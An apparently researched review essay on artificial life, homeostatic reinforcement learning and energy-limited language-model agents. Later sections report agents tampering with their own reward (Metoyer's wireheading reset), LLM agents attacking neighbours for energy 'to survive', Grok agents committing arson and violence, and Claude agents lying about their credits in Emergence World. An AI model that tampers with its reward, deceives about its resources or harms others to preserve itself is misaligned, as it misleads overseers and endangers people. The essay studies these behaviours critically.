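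Yaeger found that similar colonies evolved even when dead organisms left no food behind, so the organisms didn't need to eat their young to benefit from staying put. Free births made such colonies common, but he concluded that their main advantage was having mates close by. People who collect examples of programs exploiting loopholes often describe these organisms as breeding in order to eat their young, which overstates the importance of the food.

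In another world, which had deadly edges, organisms evolved that spun rapidly, which kept them away from the edges. In the last run that Yaeger reports, some organisms sought out food and circled it while eating. He identified most of these behaviours by watching, so his descriptions are better evidence that such behaviours can evolve than of how often they do.

### Populations that never start over

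Faster computers have made much larger worlds possible. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) ran thousands of agents for a million steps on a 200-by-400 grid without resetting the world or the population. Agents reproduce if they keep their energy above a threshold for long enough, and die if it falls too low. Food grows faster near other food, so eating everything in a patch can destroy it.

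Three of the five runs collapsed. In the run the researchers analysed most closely, agents that travelled in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they passed came to coexist with others that stayed beside a patch and ate from it sparingly.

The researchers then tested 50 evolved agents alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine ate more greedily where food was scarce and held back where it was plentiful. Holding back had no benefit in these tests, because the researchers had turned off food regrowth. The nine agents were apparently following a habit that had helped their ancestors.

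*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) added robots that agents can program by sending them messages. In a world of 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began travelling along diagonal strips of land, which they and the robots made more fertile. The population's energy use rose sharply, then fell when the strips broke down. Lu and colleagues call this rudimentary agriculture and tool use. However, the robots' work uses no energy, just as giving birth used none in early PolyWorld, so we can't tell whether farming would still be worthwhile if the robots had to eat. Lu and colleagues also report that results vary greatly with the starting conditions, and they leave experiments that switch off parts of the system to future work.

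In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents and compared different versions of them. Each agent needs water, energy and "biomass", the material bodies are made of. When an agent dies, its biomass stays where the agent died.

In one run on a simulated beach, agents without a compass to sense which way they were facing kept wandering inland and dying of thirst. Their bodies carried nearly all the biomass out of the water, and the population went extinct after about 185,000 steps. In a matching run with a compass, some agents began walking inland to eat the remains and then returning to the water. They cleared the beach within about 50,000 steps, and the population survived to the end of the run, at 2 million steps. With a compass, this behaviour evolved in all four runs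 at each world size of 256 by 256 or larger, and less reliably in smaller worlds.

In an ocean world, agents that could see moved less, ate more and supported larger populations than blind ones. Sighted agents attacked less often, but about three quarters of their attacks killed another agent. Blind agents sometimes killed in as large a share of their attacks, perhaps because they had crowded together, so a high kill rate alone doesn't prove skilled hunting.

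### Does scarcity favour larger brains?

Many biologists have argued that animals evolved large brains to cope with changing surroundings. Heesom-Green and colleagues' foragers offer a way to test this idea, because the colours that marked good food and poison could change with the seasons. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with agents using a fixed amount of energy per step and once with agents using more energy if they had larger neural networks.

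When the energy needed to run a network was fixed regardless of its size, networks grew at much the same rate however many seasons there were. When larger networks used more energy, agents in the world with four seasons evolved smaller networks than agents in worlds with one or two. Frequent change made food harder to get, which left less energy to run a large network.

In a follow-up, *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) let some populations evolve in an unchanging world before the seasons began. These populations ended up with larger networks and found more food than populations that had faced abrupt, unpredictable changes from the start. Large networks evolved more readily in the unchanging world, even though they were useful in the harsher seasonal one.

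*Information-driven evolution in energy-constrained cellular automata* (2026) found a similar trend toward low energy use in a world with no fitness function. Each agent loses energy in proportion to how unpredictable its internal states are, and over long runs, simple and stable controllers took over. That is roughly what anyone would expect from this rule, but it counts against the idea that a struggle for energy will always produce greater intelligence.

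### Is there still a score?

Removing the fitness function doesn't remove the designer's influence. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) started 12 populations of 512 agents with a score for acquiring energy and reduced its weight to zero over 2,000 generations. In seven populations, genetic changes kept appearing and lasting afterwards. But according to a companion paper, *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), the program selects survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, their success in acquiring resources and the stability of their interactions. It therefore still ranks agents by the designer's criteria, without combining them into a single score.

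Hamon's and Bejjani's worlds have no such ranking. Their designers still had to choose how much energy agents use and where to set thresholds, and Hamon and colleagues had to tune these values to get a stable world. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) goes further by making each cell use energy faster as the population grows. At 2,000 cells, each one uses energy about 86 times as fast as it would in a population of 800. Species with three or fewer members get a subsidy.

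Even so, the fitness score in Ge and Cheng's experiment did not reliably predict which networks would win against competitors. They recorded the score during training, then let the trained networks compete for space and energy. Networks that had learned during their lifetimes scored higher, but which networks won depended on their architecture, the particular training run and the surroundings. Three training runs per condition are enough to show that the score was unreliable, but they are only weak evidence about which method is best.

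### Whose goal is survival?

In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' simulated world, producing a child uses 30 units of the parent's energy and does nothing to help the parent survive. An agent whose only goal was its own survival would never reproduce. But lineages that don't reproduce disappear, so the agents left after many generations are those that spend energy on children.

Parents there can also feed their children. Each feeding gives away 20 units, enough for about 18 steps of activity. W. D. Hamilton's rule predicts when such a sacrifice will spread:

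$$rb > c$$

Here $b$ is the gain in the recipient's reproduction, $c$ is the loss in the giver's, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. A child in this world is almost an exact copy of its single parent, so $r$ is close to 1, and feeding should spread whenever the child gains more than the parent loses.

To vary the benefit of being fed, the researchers made infants get less energy from each plant, fail more often at eating, or fail more often at moving. They ran 20 simulations at each setting. Where being fed lengthened infants' lives more, agents did more feeding, and they favoured their own offspring more strongly than chance meetings would explain. Both effects weakened when the researchers hid from agents which infants were their own, and weakened further when newborns appeared at random places instead of beside their parents.

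A lineage in this world is a series of copied networks. It can't detect that it is dying out or do anything about it, so it meets neither Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity nor Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. The lineage's survival explains why parental feeding is common, but neither the lineage nor any agent in it pursues that survival as a goal.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, separated what an individual pursues from what selection favours. Their agents, up to 450 prey and 50 predators, live, reproduce and die according to their energy. Each one is born with a random network and learns to behave in ways that earn it reward:

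$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,f + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $n$ is the amount eaten, $f$ is the effort of moving, and the two $s$ terms measure how close the nearest prey and predator are. Agents inherit the four weights $w$ from their parents with small changes. The weights start near zero, so the first agents are almost indifferent to food.

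The weight on eating became strongly positive in both species. Prey also evolved a positive reward for effort, presumably because active prey found more food, even though effort drained their energy. In two of the five runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators. These prey were also strongly attracted to other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary.

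As a control, the researchers replaced the predators with pits that took 10 units of energy from any agent that fell in, and the agents did not evolve a fear of pits. The researchers take this to show that active hunting is important. But pits don't move, and falling into one isn't always fatal, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

The reward formula doesn't include the agents' energy. They pursue food, movement and company, which tended to keep their ancestors alive long enough to reproduce, but they don't learn to seek survival itself. On Millikan's account, this history of selection could be enough to give them norms of their own.

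These experiments support the shaping claim but not the grounding claim. Deducting energy from parents for each birth changed which organisms flourished in PolyWorld, and making infancy harder changed how parents behaved. But Taylor-Davies and colleagues' agents can't sense their own energy. They see only their surroundings and have no memory, so hunger can't influence their behavior, just as it doesn't influence the behavior of Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cells.

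Kanagawa and Doya's agents do sense their energy, so hunger could affect their behavior. We could test this by giving them false energy readings. But their energy does not build or repair the networks that control them, and running out is fatal only because of a rule in the program, as with Masumori and Ikegami's forager.

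## Can an agent learn what to want from its own needs?

Kanagawa and Doya's agents learn from a reward that doesn't depend on their energy level, so a full agent gets the same reward for eating as a starving one. A designer can instead calculate the reward from the agent's needs, so that eating brings a reward only when the agent needs food.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, calculated by a formula. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward it can expect. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The theory works with any reward, and the programmer normally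 picks one, such as a point for winning at chess. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this leaves open what makes anything rewarding to an animal.

### Reward as a fall in drive

The psychologist Clark Hull argued in the 1940s that animals act to reduce their bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula for reward. Each internal variable $h_i$, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a preferred value $h_i^*$, called its set point. Drive is the distance of the whole internal state $H$ from the set points, and reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

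$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ control how steeply drive rises and how the needs interact. For a single need with $n=2$ and $m=1$, drive is the squared distance from the set point.

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 3 units. A meal takes an agent at level 4 to level 7, which reduces its drive from $6^2 = 36$ to $3^2 = 9$ and gives it a reward of 27. The same meal takes an agent at level 9 to level 12, which raises its drive from 1 to 4 and gives it a reward of $-3$. The agent therefore learns to eat when it is hungry and stop when it is full, without a separate rule for stopping.

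An animal can't wait until it has digested a meal to learn how the meal affects its body. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates this effect from taste and smell. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. The estimate can be wrong, which may be why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener that contains no energy.

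### What discounting changes

Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the difference between the first drive and the last, because everything in between cancels:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

Two agents start at level 4. One eats two meals and reaches 10, earning a total reward of $27 + 9 = 36$. The other first drops to level 1 and then eats three meals, earning $-45 + 45 + 27 + 9 = 36$. Their totals are equal, although the second agent came much closer to starving.

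With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first agent earns 35.1 and the second only 23.9, because the second takes its loss early and makes it up later. Keramati and Gutkin prove a general result for paths that end at the set point:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, the path with the most discounted reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of deviations. Seeking reward is then equivalent to staying near the set point. At $\gamma = 1$ the last term vanishes, and the agent has no reason to avoid nearly starving along the way.

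Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount the future, but the explanation depends on their definition of reward. If the reward at each step were $-D$, an agent that didn't discount would still try to keep its total deviation small. In a review that eLife published with the paper, a reviewer who identifies himself as the author of the free energy principle made a broader complaint. He found it "a little self-evident" that optimal control can regulate a body, and asked why homeostasis would require it.

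### Does the agent want to survive?

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives a version of the formula for episodes that end anywhere:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}\big) - \gamma^{T-1} D_T$$

The last term equals the loss the agent would incur if it stayed at the final drive $D_T$ forever. For an agent with a set point of 10, starving to death at level 0 therefore carries the same penalty as living at level 0 indefinitely.

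But suppose someone switches the agent off at level 10, the set point. Its drive is zero, so the last term is zero too. Had it continued, its further rewards could not have added up to more than zero, because no state is better than the set point. Under this reward, the agent loses nothing by being switched off there, but would lose something by continuing and getting hungry again. It avoids starvation because starvation is far from the set point, not because starvation would end its existence.

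Yoshida (2018) used a reward derived from probability theory, and the agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their essential variables. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes Yoshida's approach as maximising the probability of surviving over many steps. On this description, survival is the agents' target only because the designer chose it.

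Any agent that learns by trial and error also can't learn from its own death. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from the set point without knowing which direction led toward it. Because every step away was punishing, the agents tended to turn back before getting far. Among 100,000 agents, each run for 1,500 steps, the greatest deviation from the set point was 61 units. This is only partly reassuring, since nothing in the simulation drained the agents' stores, and an agent that could die at a deviation of 50 units would have needed luck to survive.

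### What agents learn from needs alone

The reward formula has no term for finding food, so an agent has to learn to do that. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents to control their bodies' movements in fine detail, using only rewards computed from each agent's bodily state. They compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that rewarding reductions in drive worked best.

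In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), the same four researchers gave agents images as well as signals from their bodies. According to Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, the agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal states, because an agent that stays still can't get food. The 2024 paper also related the fall in drive to "reward shaping", a standard technique that makes a task easier to learn by adding rewards along the way. This may help explain why defining reward as the fall in drive worked better than the other definitions.

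In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, agents trained with a homeostatic reward in Crafter, a simple survival game, learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. A programmer would normally need to write a separate reward for each of these skills. Here the game world determined how a shelter, for example, affected the state of the agent's body.

Agents can also learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the signal without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents with homeostatic reward learned to do the same. An ordinary thermostat can't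 learn this because it responds only to the present temperature.

An agent can learn to want shelter, or warmth before the cold arrives, because these lead to lower drive. It learns such instrumental goals but not the needs themselves. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover rewards such as novelty or company, which have no obvious set point, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young.

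### Switching, hoarding and neglect

With squared distance, each need adds its own term to the drive, so thirst makes no difference to the value of a meal. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with $n > m > 1$, which make the needs compete. If $n=4$ and $m=2$, an agent that is 6 units short of food and has enough water still earns 27 from a meal of 3 units. If it is also 9 units short of water, the meal earns only 7.1:

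$$\sqrt{6^4 + 9^4} - \sqrt{3^4 + 9^4} \approx 88.6 - 81.5 = 7.1$$

A drink of 3 units would earn the agent 37.7. After the drink, it is 6 units short of both food and water, so a meal and a drink are equally attractive. If it happens to eat next, another meal would earn only 1.1, while a drink would earn 24.4. The agent switches back and forth because each meal or drink makes the other need more pressing by comparison.

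Hoarding can result from the same drive to stay near a set point. Suppose water is six steps from food, and the agent uses 1 unit of energy per step. If it leaves the food with its energy at the set point of 10, it reaches the water at 4, and its squared deviations along the way add up to 91. If it first fills up to 13, it reaches the water at 7, and the total is 28, including the deviations from being too full at the start.

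Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler (2025), in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, found this behaviour in simulated foragers that minimised both their deviations from their set points and the effort of moving. Where resources were sparse, the foragers stocked up on one before looking for others. Their behaviour could be broken down into a few simple policies, each serving one need, and their internal state determined which policy they followed. Changing a set point could suddenly produce a quite different strategy, even in the same world.

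Another design gives each need its own learner and lets the learners compete over what the agent does next. Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared this arrangement to having multiple selves, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin report that it improved efficiency in complex environments.

An agent may also neglect a need because it doesn't notice it. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, tested foragers whose sense of their own bodies was unreliable. The foragers used active inference, a method related to Friston's free energy principle, in which preferred observations replace rewards. When a forager attended equally to four internal signals, one of them a dummy unrelated to any need, each reading was correct 65 per cent of the time. When it attended mainly to the need it believed most urgent, its reading of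 that need was correct 90 per cent of the time and its other readings about 57 per cent.

Foragers survived 41 per cent of trials when they shifted attention to their most urgent need, up from 20 per cent without this change. Attending to the least urgent need was worse than attending equally to all of them. Where hunger was nearly always the main problem, permanently attending to hunger worked just as well, so the advantage of shifting attention depends on different needs becoming urgent at different times.

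A later experiment, reported by Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, made drinking dangerous. Entering water relieved the forager's thirst but submerged it, and it lost oxygen underwater twice as fast as it could regain it on land. Foragers lasted for 56 per cent of an episode on average. Sharper sensing of the most urgent need raised this to 83 per cent, or to 94 per cent when combined with a stronger preference for whatever relieved hunger or thirst. The stronger preference alone gave 67 per cent, an increase that could have been due to chance, though a larger experiment found that it helped on average.

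The stronger preference kept foragers further from death, so they experienced fewer bodily states. They learned slightly more about the states they visited and little about the rest. An agent that regulates itself well may therefore be poorly prepared for an emergency.

### A need that can be full

A designer who wants an agent to eat could also reward it for every unit of food, or count only shortages as drive. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) includes a variant of homeostatic regulation that counts deviations in only one direction. The table shows the reward for a 3-unit meal under each design, using a set point of 10 and squared distance from it.

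| Level before the meal | Reward per unit eaten | Only shortage counts | Shortage and surplus count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | $-3$ |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | $-9$ |

An agent that gets a reward of 3 for every meal never has a reason to stop eating. If only shortages below 10 units count against the agent, eating beyond 10 brings no immediate gain but delays the next shortage. When the agent uses 1 unit per step, filling up to 13 delays the shortage by three steps and filling up to 100 delays it by ninety, so an agent that looks ahead will eat as much as it can hold. The need has an upper limit only if a surplus also counts against the agent, as it does in Keramati and Gutkin's formula.

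Even then, the limit applies only to what is inside the body. An agent at its set point might still guard a food source or store food nearby for later, which matters to whether bounded goals are safe.

Metoyer tested whether a bounded need at least keeps an agent from cheating. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They also had three artificial needs that grew over time, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of wireheading, which means tampering with one's own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

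The needs started with a total drive of 0.75, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from relieving them, whether it cheated or not. Completing the task was worth more. In each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more by reaching the goal than it could by any route that didn't reach it. The best plan was to use the reset once or twice and still complete the task.

The cap limited how much the agents could gain by cheating, but the learning algorithm still failed to find this better plan. Training succeeded in 71 of 80 runs without the reset but in only 2 of 80 with it, and the policies of the agents that failed remained close to random. Every run succeeded when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but a penalty of 0.01 was too small.

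Some other agents neglected two of their needs without tampering. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need to pick things up, while the other two needs rose to their maximum. In every layout, this earned them less than the best route to the goal would have.

The reset does no harm in Metoyer's world, because the needs there are only numbers used to calculate the reward. An animal that switched off its hunger without eating would soon starve. Animals can also satisfy a signal without meeting the need behind it, as when they consume saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, but they can't survive that way for long.

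### A network that depends on its own answers

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man have proposed building machines that are vulnerable in this way. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticises earlier "homeostatic" systems whose designers told them to keep some arbitrary value within a range. Failing to keep the value in range did not affect how these systems operated.

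Their own system is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lower its learning rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. The learning rate controls how far the network adjusts itself after each example. About every 100 images, the network can accept or refuse the current digit's effect. It tests both choices on recent images and accepts only if the new rate would have made it more accurate.

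To make the task harder, the researchers kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs of digits. After one swap, the network might have to label every 0 as a 9. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random.

When the labels never changed, the constant learning rate gave the best results, and the self-regulating network did slightly worse. At 500 label swaps per pass through the data, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. The self-regulating network also did well when calm and turbulent periods alternated, although it tended to keep its learning rate high after the turbulence ended.

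Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to vulnerability, since a network that misreads a digit may misjudge what the digit will do to it. In their published algorithm, however, the effect depends on the label the network predicts, so a network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 gets the effect of an 8. The predicted digit only determines whether the network considers a higher or lower rate, and the test on recent images determines whether it makes the change.

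The network might therefore do just as well if a coin toss replaced the digit. A fairer comparison would use a network that considers random changes and keeps those that pass the same test. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, such as Adam. Their experiment shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the world keeps changing, but not that vulnerability helps.

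### Who chooses the set point?

If we change the set point in the earlier example from 10 to 5, an agent at level 4 gets a reward of $-3$ instead of 27 for a meal of 3 units. The agent will learn to refuse food it used to seek, though nothing about its body or its world has changed. The main objection to treating homeostatic reward as a source of an agent's own goals is therefore that the set point and the drive function seem to be derived norms, like the setting on a thermostat.

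One reply is to let evolution choose the set points. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that natural selection fixed the set points and exponents of real animals, and a programmer could let simulated agents inherit theirs with small changes. Agents with very low set points would starve in the first shortage, and those with very high ones would waste time eating. Metoyer cites earlier work by Satinder Singh and colleagues that searched for reward functions in a similar way, but selected those that best served the designer's measure of fitness. Agents that simply live or die, like Kanagawa and Doya's, don't need such a measure. Set points that evolved this way would have a history of selection, which is enough for an intrinsic norm on Millikan's account. A defender of autopoiesis would still ask what makes the set point good for the agent now.

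The other reply is to let physical failure determine what an agent needs. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, start from the fact that an agent's sensors, motors and decision-making are part of the world and can break. In a terminal state, none of these works and no action leads to any other state. If an agent drifts towards such states unless it uses energy to stay away, avoiding them gives it a homeostatic drive. In one of their examples, an agent needs some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave simulations to later work.

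Physical failure gives a robot limits that nobody has to write into a reward, just as chemistry sets the survival threshold of Barandiaran and Egbert's cell. But these limits don't determine a set point. If a robot's motors stop when its battery falls to 5 per cent, for example, we still don't know whether it should recharge at 10 per cent or at 50.

Data on actual failures could help fill this gap. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin mention an argument that the shape of the drive function matches how an animal's chance of survival depends on its internal state. A designer could therefore define drive as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the measured chance of surviving the next day. If $p$ is 0.5 at level 4 and 0.9 at level 7, a meal that takes the agent from level 4 to level 7 earns a reward of $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$. The designer would still choose the period of a day, but the other numbers would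 come from measurements.

Somebody would also still have to connect the chance of survival to the reward. An animal's brain registers hunger, and it runs on the food that hunger makes the animal look for. In the simulations described here, the drive calculation and the learning algorithm run on a computer whose power supply doesn't depend on what the agent does, so an agent that lost its drive would keep running. Man and colleagues' network is somewhat closer to the animal, because the quantity it regulates affects how well it learns, but the computer would keep running at any learning rate.

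## What do language-model agents do when they can run out of energy?

The learning agents described so far began with no idea that food was useful and had to acquire it through trial and error or selection. A language model has already learned this from human writing. In the experiments described here, its weights (the numbers that make up its network) stay fixed while the agent runs, so its energy level can affect its next choice only through the text it receives. The wording of the prompt therefore matters as much as the energy rules.

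### Foragers without a stated aim

Masumori and Ikegami set no goal in their prompt, but they do tell the agent, "If your energy drops below zero, you die". They list the energy each action uses, including 150 units to reproduce, and the 50 units an energy source provides. They also give the agent the option to "attack and kill" other agents for their energy, and at every step they ask for its "thoughts and feelings". Anyone could guess from this prompt what the experiment was about.

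The researchers borrowed the setting from Sugarscape and had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose the agents' moves. Each agent sees a 5-by-5 area around it, can send messages to its neighbours, and keeps notes for three steps. Alone on a grid with food, every model collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the food's coordinates as when it showed a map made of text characters. Poor foraging may therefore reflect trouble reading the map rather than a weak tendency to seek food.

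Agents running on GPT-4o-mini also reproduced without being told to, mostly soon after they had the necessary 150 units of energy. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this shows "intrinsic reproductive drives". But reproducing uses energy that the parent needs to survive, and these agents have no evolutionary history that could explain why they do it. The prompt lists reproduction among a few possible actions, so the agents may have tried it only because it was listed.

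### Two agents and no food

In the harshest test, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere on the grid. An agent that killed its neighbour at once would have about 40 units, enough to stand still for 20 extra steps before it starved too. The agents saw only their immediate surroundings, so they couldn't know that the rest of the grid had no food.

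GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials. One attacker, whose model the paper doesn't identify, wrote that attacking "may be the only way to survive" and sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

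These percentages are less precise than they sound, because they almost certainly come from only six trials per condition. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 also shared 0.333 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is exactly what two shares in one trial and none in five others would produce. With six trials, GPT-4o's rate means that it attacked in five. The table gives the results as counts out of six, along with the results of a second test involving poison.

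| Model | Attacked | Attacked in "game" | Shared | Shared in "game" | Followed instruction, poison | Followed instruction, safe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
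| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, so its true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36 to over 99 per cent. If the game sentence made no difference, a gap as wide as five attacks against one would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 83 per cent from one of 50 per cent would take about 30 trials per condition.

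GPT-4o attacked less often in the version described as a game, although the energy rules were identical in both versions and only the description changed. If the drop is real, GPT-4o was responding to the description at least as much as to its shortage of energy. Masumori and Ikegami instead take the drop as a sign that its aggression "may reflect genuine survival instincts rather than strategic game-playing", presumably because a model that thought it was only playing would have attacked just as often in the game.

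### Walking into poison

In the poison test, agents were instructed to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the path crossed a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on it would "die soon". GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each followed the instruction in all six trials when the path was safe, but in only two of six when it was poisoned. GPT-4o-mini's count barely changed, from three to two.

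GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction every time, whether or not the route was poisoned. They advanced 6.7 steps on average on the poisoned route, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so most of them probably died before reaching the treasure.

The models that killed for energy didn't always avoid the poison, which suggests that a single survival instinct doesn't explain both tests. GPT-4o killed for energy and avoided the poison. But Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of its trials and always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away and usually refused to cross. An agent that cares only about its task might also refuse to cross, since it can't collect treasure if it dies, and survival would then be an instrumental goal.

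### Newer models

These trials used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published an exact repeat with 2026 models. In the closest study, *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each agent constantly loses energy and has to pay credits to recharge. It starts with three credits and earns more by persuading other agents to vote for it.

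| Town | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 |
| All four models mixed | 3 of 10 |

In Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the prompt warned agents "YOU WILL DIE" if their energy reached zero, and listed "to live" first among their ultimate goals. The Grok agents were nevertheless all dead within about four days, after a wave of violence and arson. The company's own summary reports that the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but failed to do what was needed to survive and died within a week. These agents may have lacked the ability to plan over several days rather than the inclination.

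The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but they lied about their resources. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' pleas for help with the credit record and found 18 cases in which a Claude agent claimed to be out of credits, or made a similar false claim, while it still had some. This comparison is better evidence than an agent's account of its feelings because it shows whether the claim was true. It doesn't show why the agent lied, and the agents had good reason to want credits, since they needed them to do what the prompt asked.

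The results come from one representative run per town, although the researchers report that repeated runs were broadly the same. They also used the cheaper models in each company's range.

### A price on thinking

Masumori and Ikegami's foragers use 1 unit of energy to send a message, but their reasoning uses none, however long it is. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, written with Lukas Galke Poech, made writing the main expense. Each call to a model costs

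$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, and $S$ is the model's size, roughly in billions of parameters. If a model of size 4 generates 4,000 tokens, it pays $0.015 \times 4{,}000 \times 2 = 120$ units. A model of size 9 pays $0.015 \times 4{,}000 \times 3 = 180$ for the same number.

Five small models ran together as agents for up to 30 rounds. They earned energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents that answered the same question correctly split the reward. Before choosing their actions, agents could make recommendations to one another, which also used tokens. An agent whose energy reached zero became inactive until another agent donated some.

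When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three 4B models stayed active for all 30 rounds in all five runs. Qwen3-8B lasted 14.0 rounds on average and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 5.2. The 4B models earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units of energy for every unit they used, while the two larger models earned 0.55 and 0.38.

The researchers then removed the size penalty, so that every model used 0.015 units of energy per token. No agent became inactive, and all of them earned more energy than they used. However, the change lowered the rate for every model as well as making it equal, since 4,000 tokens now took 60 units instead of 120 or 180. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers would have had to set every model's rate to the old average.

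The comparison is more useful for a different question, which is whether agents write less when writing is expensive. Dividing the energy that each agent used per round by its price per token gives approximately the number of tokens it generated:

| Model | Tokens per round with size penalty | Tokens per round without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3,500 | 3,700 |
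| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10,000 | 10,200 |

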